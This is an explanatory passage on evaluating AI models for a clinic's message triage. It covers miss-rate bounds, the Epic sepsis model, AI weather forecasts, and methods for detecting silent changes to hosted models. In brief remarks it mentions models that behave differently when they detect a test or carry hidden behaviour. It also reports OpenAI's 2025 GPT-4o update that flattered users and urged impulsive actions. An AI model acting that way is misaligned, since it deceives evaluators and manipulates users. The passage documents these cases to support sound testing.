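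The upper bound is cautious, so it can mislead a clinic that treats it as a best estimate. Suppose one model has missed 20 of 3,000 urgent messages and another has missed none of 300. Their upper bounds are 0.97% and 0.99%, so a clinic comparing them would choose the first. But the first model's miss rate is probably close to 0.7%, and the second's is probably lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire when the figure is used in a later decision. They recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from what people already know and updates it with the new results. If a clinic gave its experience with similar models about the same weight as a record of two misses in 40 messages, it would add those numbers to each model's record. It would then expect a miss rate of 22/3,040, or 0.72%, from the first model and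 2/340, or 0.59%, from the second.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula treats the 300 messages as separate pieces of evidence. If 100 patients had each written three times about the same complaint, a model that understood the first message would nearly always understand the other two. The clinic would effectively have closer to 100 cases than 300, and the bound would be about 3%. The clinic can avoid this by keeping only one message from each patient about each episode of illness.

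The test messages must also resemble the ones to come. A set the clinic collected between June and August will contain few cases of flu. Even a well-chosen sample supports a claim only about the average over its mix of patients. If 5% of urgent messages are in Haitian Creole, the 300 will include about 15 of them, and even with no misses among those 15, the miss rate in that language could still be as high as 18%.

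The clinic can count only the misses that somebody notices. Nurses can overlook the same urgent message that the model overlooked, and a patient who ends up at another hospital may never appear in the clinic's records. If the clinic learns of only half the misses, the chance that its record looks clean is (1 − p/2)ⁿ, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

Picking the best model after seeing the test results causes a different problem. If 20 models each miss 1% of urgent messages, and each is tested on a separate set of 300 urgent messages, there is a 63% chance that at least one will miss none. A buyer who hears only about that model will overestimate it. This can happen with a supplier's advertisement or the clinic's own trials, so it helps to ask how many other models or prompts the tester tried.

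The calculation also assumes that the model handling next month's queue is the one that was tested, which an API customer can't take for granted. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, or have hidden behaviour that ordinary cases never trigger.

### Reliability that testing cannot establish

Engineers of safety-critical systems ran into the limits of clean records long before language models existed. Some of those systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their 1993 paper. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than three centuries.

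In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a way to show that software is extremely reliable without an impractical amount of testing, and didn't find one. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers correct faults, still required far too much testing. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the good versions could outvote a faulty one. This gives very high reliability only if the versions fail independently, an assumption they found problematic.

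The clinic would face the same difficulty if it ran every message through two models and moved up any message that either one flagged. If each model misses 1% of urgent messages and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01% of urgent messages. If the second model also misses half of the urgent messages that the first one misses, both will miss 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini distinguished between building a system that is reliable enough and demonstrating that it is, and thought that demonstrating it was more often infeasible. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show this by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

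A clinic can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion and still need decades of evidence. Suppose it wants the model to close messages without anyone reading them, and would accept no more than one missed urgent message in ten years. It receives 2,400 urgent messages a year, so the miss rate would have to be below one in 24,000. To support that claim, the clinic would need 72,000 urgent messages without a miss, which would take 30 years to receive. In general, supporting a claim of no more than one miss in a given period takes about three times that period without a miss.

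Clinics can shorten the wait by pooling results from a shared model. A hundred similar clinics using the same model version and prompt could collect those 72,000 messages in under four months. Clinics that had each trained their own classifier couldn't do this, because each classifier would need its own record. Pooling would also fail if the clinics sharing a model each rewrote the prompt or had very different patients.

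### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals have adopted a supplier's model without first testing it on their own patients. The best-documented case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. That version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the clinic's word-weight classifier, but proprietary.

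Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients in 2021. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients (MedCity News, 2021), yet it missed two-thirds of those who had sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

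Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The two tests of the model gave very different results partly because the testers labelled the cases differently, and a hospital that saw only Epic's figure wouldn't have known which definition Epic had used.

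Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, so at worst it did no better than chance. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score may have added little to what the doctor knew.

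Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported from its own tests. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84.

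The new version was clearly better, and this time the supplier's figures proved accurate, but a hospital would still have needed its own test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't give a dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 doesn't cover them.

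The model's measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a typical Michigan patient received 93 of them. An evaluation over the whole visit gives the model credit if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82 by that measure, but fell to between 0.72 and 0.75 when each score was judged separately, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found a wider gap, with an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by individual prediction. A nurse deciding whether to respond to a single alert needs the figure for individual predictions.

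Using the model may also have made it look more accurate. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. A clinic would have the same problem if nurses saw the model's label before making their own judgment.

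### Weather models and record-breaking days

Weather agencies gather evidence much faster than hospitals because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. Kahneman and Klein look for this kind of quick, clear feedback in an expert's training.

In December 2025 the US National Weather Service, part of NOAA, began using a pre-trained model in its regular forecasting. The service took GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind had trained on about four decades of reconstructed past weather, and fine-tuned it on NOAA's own data. Because the service had GraphCast's parameters, it could retrain the model and control its versions. According to NOAA (2025), the resulting model, AIGFS, produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of GFS, the agency's traditional model. AIGFS complements GFS, which calculates the weather from physical equations.

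NOAA had been running trial versions since May 2025. In *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, Frolov, Wang and colleagues showed that retrained versions of GraphCast predicted the paths of Atlantic tropical cyclones better than GFS did but made the storms too weak. The December announcement acknowledged the same problem. According to NOAA's *Change Log* (2025), however, a new training method had already made the intensity forecasts comparable to those of GFS. But the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) lists such a change as new in version 1.1, released in July 2026.

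Outsiders can judge the service's AI models without relying on either account, because since June 2026 it has published charts comparing the models' forecasts with observations (*Service Change Notice 26-60*, 2026). Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* that the first version of AIGFS predicted large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than GFS and reduced the error in average temperature over the continental United States. They consider standardised scoring critical to forecasters' trust, because AI models make different kinds of errors from physics-based ones.

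Most days have unremarkable weather, so a model can have an excellent average record while doing badly on the days when the weather kills people. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They divided the world's land into small grid cells and found the highest and lowest values for each cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period covered by most of the models' training data. They then collected every case from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, though a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

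GraphCast and most of the other AI models in the study beat the leading European physics-based model, HRES, on average. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted record heat as too mild, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme values in their training data. They also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, which is the kind of shared failure that worried Butler and Finelli. NOAA has had its best results from combining 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, which outperforms either set alone on most measures.

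In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because its AI models had learned to forecast an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast 39°C, which is below the record, despite the even chance of breaking it. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 42°C. Testing only on days when a record fell favours HRES because it leaves out HRES's false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests that avoid it, but these still compared single forecasts.

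Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles from Google against the European physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI ensembles reduced the error in the predicted probability of record heat by 24% and 21%. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble. Correcting the physics-based forecasts for their past errors lowered their share to a similar level, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

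It is uncertain which heat records were set in 2022. The study used two standard reconstructions of that year's weather, one with 622,799 heat records and the other with 795,818, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly performed better on one reconstruction, but results on the other were mixed. They also performed better on readings from 5,778 weather stations, though half the records at those stations were hotter than anything the AI ensembles had forecast.

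The better evidence now favours AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble for record heat, at least for 2022. Wessel and colleagues didn't test cold or wind, and they don't rule out that AI models have trouble with weather more extreme than any in their training data. A forecaster with only a single AI forecast should still take the warning from Zhang and colleagues seriously. The first version of AIGFS produced a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error. A clinic is in a weaker position than these researchers because it will never have thousands of unprecedented emergencies on which to test its model.

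### Forecasting contests

AI systems also compete with people at predicting elections, company results and other events. The forecasting platform Metaculus tests AI models on questions whose answers aren't yet known and scores them once they are, so the answers can't have been in the training data (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in Metaculus' Spring 2026 Cup. Among forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it ranked 33rd of 54, so part of its lead over the wider field probably came from answering more questions.

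A bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Cup and 23rd of 539 in the fall. Suppliers have since released much stronger models, so anyone who ruled out AI forecasters because of such results would be judging them by weaker systems.

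## Whether the model in use is still the model that was tested

Good test results may also no longer apply if the model is replaced. A clinic that tested a model in March and relies on it in September needs the March results to apply to the system now reading its messages. The model's name in the clinic's software may be the same, but the name only determines where the supplier's computers send each message, so the model behind it may have changed.

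### What a test result is about

A hosted model's answers depend on more than its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses "configuration" to mean everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test. Besides the weights, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), misuse filters, document-retrieval software, hardware, serving software, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The clinic controls some of these parts. If it pastes its triage protocol into every input and then revises the protocol, its old test results come from a different configuration.

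Users can notice a change even when the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter text. That line lowered performance by 3% on one of the company's evaluations. Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

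A test result depends on the model's name having a property that Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. A name has this property over a stated context, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if everyone who uses the name in that context reaches the same configuration. For example, Git, a system for recording versions of code, labels each version with a hash, a string computed from the contents, so the same hash always leads to the same code. Git also has branches, which are names that programmers deliberately move to the newest version. If a supplier moves a model's name in the same way, a test result may be true of some configuration, but nobody can later establish which one.

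### Hundreds of codes behind six names

OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with some API responses. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, from one account with fixed settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

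GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and the most common one appeared in 7.2% of responses. Developers treat models with a date in their names as frozen versions, but these varied too. The steadiest was the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024, which returned 37 codes, and its most common code appeared in 18.8% of responses. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that none of the six endpoints, the addresses at which an API serves a model, was stable enough to tie a test result to.

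The study counted codes and did not compare answers, so it is unknown how many of these changes would alter a triage decision. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and the code may change whenever a request goes to a different group of machines running the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, which a count of codes cannot establish. The codes do seem to be related to the model. OpenAI was directing plain "GPT-4o" to the August 2024 version, and the two names shared 121 codes, while the May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. The many codes for one dated version may therefore come from different ways of running the same model.

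In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of 19 OpenAI endpoints and detected no change in any of them. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 codes. The two studies covered different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues counted only large shifts. Still, most of the recorded changes probably make little difference to the answers, so a clinic that investigated every new code would waste nearly all of its effort.

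### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some changes to a model matter even though its name stays the same. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without renaming the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day.

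OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the release process did not stop the update. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

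A clinic that called a date-stamped version of the model through the API would probably have avoided the update, but a nurse who pasted messages into ChatGPT would have been using the new model by Friday without knowing it.

### Detecting a change from outside

The least expensive way to detect a change in a model is to compare the probabilities it calculates as it writes, which most users never see. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Retraining a model usually shifts many of these numbers slightly, even if the wording of its answers stays the same.

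The numbers also fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the supplier's machines process each request together with those of other customers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They send a one-letter prompt, "x", several times, ask for a single token of output, and average the log-probability of each candidate token. Later they do the same again. With aᵢ and bᵢ as the two averages for token i, and k tokens in all, the measure of change is

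S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 in March and −0.54, −1.12 and −2.52 in April. The differences are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, so S is 0.08. A permutation test checks whether ordinary fluctuation could produce that value. It mixes the March and April responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004. An S that large would rarely arise if the month made no difference, so something has probably changed.

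Chauvin and colleagues tested the log-probability method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Some versions had received a single step of fine-tuning, and others had lost some of their weights or had random noise added to the weights. The AUC, here the chance that an altered model gives a larger S than an unaltered one, was 0.915. Comparing scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions gave 0.878, and comparing samples of longer answers gave 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers. The margins of error for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the lower price of log-probabilities is a clearer advantage than their higher AUC.

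The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

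Log-probabilities were available from only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers. Three methods from 2026 need only the text a model returns.

One way to detect a change in a model is to find inputs for which its two most probable next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most probable token, but when two are this close, tiny fluctuations determine which one it picks, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. At every check, they then send five of these inputs three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same one all three times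 a quarter of the time, but it will do so on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. On 53 commercial endpoints it found eight lasting changes in 23 days, one of which matched a public notice that the host had redirected an old model's name to a different model. It can't be used everywhere, since the researchers found no suitable input on 22% of the endpoints they searched, in a few cases because the supplier hid the start of the model's reasoning. It also requires setting the temperature to zero, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026.

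*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model endpoint. Each check sends 800 short requests using a fixed set of prompts and applies a permutation test to the returned text. In trials, the first check after a change detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy of the weights, but a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 went undetected for 18 checks. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have changed. For example, one host confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. In November 2025, another company's copy of the model Kimi K2 set off the alarm at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint never did.

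A supplier could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by calculating how surprising each returned answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counting the answers that are too surprising. In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API charges, gave at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered a tenth of requests. The method wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the advertised model at most 7% of the time. It requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. It can also miss a closely related model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform and writing long answers, the chance of detection never exceeded 7%.

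A supplier that recognised the test prompts could send them to the old configuration and everything else to the new one. A clinic can make this hard by testing with its own patient messages, which look just like its daily traffic.

### Rerunning the clinic's own cases

An alarm that detects a change in the model doesn't show whether urgent messages will now wait at the bottom of the queue more often. To find out, the clinic can keep 300 messages labelled urgent, along with the model's original answers, then send the messages through again after an update and compare the answers.

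Suppose 12 messages that the model used to flag are now wrong and three that it used to miss are now right. The other 285 results are the same as before, so they don't help to show whether the model got better or worse. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the 15 changed results would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often 15 tosses would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction:

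p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get zero, one, two or three newly right results among the 15. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 28 reruns, so the clinic has fairly good evidence that the model has become worse at this task.

It matters that the clinic compares the model's results on each message before and after the update. If the model missed 12 of the 300 messages before the update, it now misses 21. Someone who treated those totals as results from two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might dismiss the difference.

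The rerun also shows the size of the loss. Nine more misses in 300 is equivalent to six more in a month with 200 urgent messages. The clinic can weigh that against the drawbacks of going back to the old version or having nurses read the bottom of the queue sooner. A general alarm might have reported a large change even if the update had only altered how the model phrased its answers.

Staff must not have used any of the 300 messages to write the prompt, because the original score on such messages was partly luck and would tend to fall in a rerun even if the model had not changed.

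Small losses are hard to confirm. If an update causes five new errors and corrects none, p is 0.0625, and a clinic that acts only below 0.05 would not act. Nurses should still read the five messages, because five misses about the same symptom would be worrying whatever the p-value. Even if no result changes, the 3/n rule means that the model could handle up to 1% of urgent messages differently. The clinic should also rerun some ordinary messages, since an update may increase false alarms instead.

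Frequent reruns produce more false alarms. A clinic that tested every week at the 5% level could expect up to two or three a year even if the model never changed. Leshin and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the evidence from successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. The clinic could run one of the less demanding methods every hour and send the 300 messages only when that method raises an alarm or the supplier announces an update.

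### Keeping the tested model, and what it costs

A clinic that downloads an open-weight model can check the file's hash to confirm that its copy is still the one that was tested, and it can keep the serving software unchanged. But it has to pay for hardware and for someone to run the model, and nobody will fix the model's faults for it. Renting the same model from a hosting company avoids those costs, but the clinic loses control over changes, as the suspected changes to hosted open-weight models suggest.

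Pinning a version is much cheaper. The clinic requests a dated version of a closed model rather than a name such as "chat-latest", which OpenAI last redirected to its current ChatGPT model on 7 October 2026. This protects the clinic from planned replacements until the supplier retires that version, but it may not protect it from changes to filters or hardware. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version dated 29 September 2025 after 14 months, on 30 November 2026.

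The clinic needs 15 months to receive the 3,000 urgent messages that would support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Even if it had started collecting them on that version's first day, the model would have become unavailable a month before it had enough. The clinic would still have about 2,800 labelled messages, and could run them all through the replacement in a day.

Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so users can't overlook the change. An automatic upgrade is easier to miss. When Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud service on 31 March 2026, it moved customers with standard deployments to GPT-4.1 wherever a matching offering existed. Their software would have kept running on a model they might never have tested.

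A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes as well as retirements. If the clinic can get such a clause, the notice gives it time to rerun its cases. The supplier may still have to judge which changes are worth reporting, and OpenAI thought its April 2025 update too subtle to announce. It would therefore help if the clause named the parts whose changes must be reported, including system prompts and filters. Suppliers already commonly give notice of retirements, though the length varies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows three months for one GPT-4o model, and in July 2026 OpenAI gave six months for a group of audio models.

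Cryptographic attestation would let the clinic confirm which configuration answered, without seeing the weights or taking the supplier's word for it. The supplier runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which records the weights and serving configuration and signs each answer with a key linked to that record. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the strongest protection against a supplier that hides a change, unless the supplier controls the whole attestation system. Attestation needs the supplier's cooperation, a lot of engineering and a system for managing keys that doesn't yet exist for AI services. It would also register harmless changes. If one dated version runs in dozens of configurations, the clinic would receive dozens of different records and have to decide which to accept.

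Some researchers want to replace the protected hardware with a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes each, proofs for the clinic's 10,000 monthly messages would take 833 hours, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

Staying with a tested model also means missing improvements. Anthropic tells customers that newer models often do better on complex topics and that it has usually deprecated models about a year after release. If the pinned model catches 188 of the clinic's 200 monthly urgent messages and its successor would catch 194, each year of waiting leaves 72 more urgent messages at the bottom of the queue. The clinic can compare the two models during the 60-day notice period, when it will receive about 400 urgent messages.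 It can send these to both models while the old one still sorts the queue, and the sign test will show whether the new one does better on the messages where they differ.

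## Checking individual answers

If the clinic can check an answer itself, it doesn't matter which version of the model produced the answer, or how. Duede holds that past success alone cannot justify trust in a deep learning model. But in a separate paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede argues that a model's opacity is "epistemically irrelevant" when scientists justify a finding by other means.

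One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric measurements and algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. Some suspected that the two were related, but nobody knew how. Researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They identified the three measurements that most influenced its predictions, used them to formulate a conjecture, then corrected and proved it. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so if the network had succeeded for some trivial reason, the mathematicians would have lost time but could not have proved a false theorem.

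Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. Duede thinks opacity causes trouble only when scientists treat a model's output as a finding in its own right, as they do with predicted protein shapes.

The clinic uses its model in both ways. When the model flags a message, a nurse reads it and decides, so the flag only suggests where to look. When the model doesn't flag a message and nobody reads it, the model's label is final. How much the clinic can gain from checking depends on how much time and effort a check takes, which varies greatly between tasks.

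### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. A common form of encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to make such a number. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two factors, each 135 digits long, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September 2026. Anyone can start to check them by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so RSA-896 should end in 391, and it does. A laptop can do the full multiplication in far less than a second and quickly test that both factors are prime.

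Multiplying the factors to check them doesn't require trusting Claude, Weis or Anthropic, where Weis works, but it confirms only that the factors are right. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also writes that RSA-2048, a much larger number, is still out of reach of ordinary computers. Multiplication can't confirm that claim, because it is about what nobody can do with them.

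A counterexample in mathematics can be nearly as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has an expression called its Jacobian determinant. If this is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, such a map can never send two points to the same place, however far apart they are. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that the conjecture is false for this map, which takes three numbers x, y and z to three others:

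F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, nearly every term vanishes and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three parts are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different points therefore go to the same place. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Checking that it equals −2 everywhere takes a page of algebra by hand or a moment with algebra software.

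The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search was unlikely to find this map, because the determinant of such a map could have had about 1,300 other terms, all of which had to cancel. Levent Alpöge announced the map on 20 July, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it independently with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), is dated the same day.

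### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking a long proof used to require expert readers, who could take months and still miss a mistake. In the language Lean, people or models can write a statement and its proof so precisely that a program can check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof must pass a check by one small component, called the kernel. A trained neural network may be too complicated for anyone to survey, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues, but a proof it writes in Lean must pass the same check as a human mathematician's.

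On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof containing that error. The problems found in one day are not enough to estimate the error rate among the other manuscripts that lack Lean code.

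Lean code is not a guarantee either, because the kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement says what people intended. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof may then exist and the kernel will accept it.

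Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought that the kernel had checked the main result.

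An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one in a few minutes, but the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, is an exception. The company Axiom has a formal proof of it, and the statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. It argues that the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem from them.

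The prose version of a proof can also differ from the Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such mismatches in several AI translations, including the one for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It also shows that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. These findings are a problem for anyone who takes the Lean code as proof that the written argument is sound. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because any valid proof of the right formal statement settles that.

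### Who checks the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. The argument was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer wrote. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving a report of it. The nanoda bug already had a fix, but the published proof had passed a week-old version.

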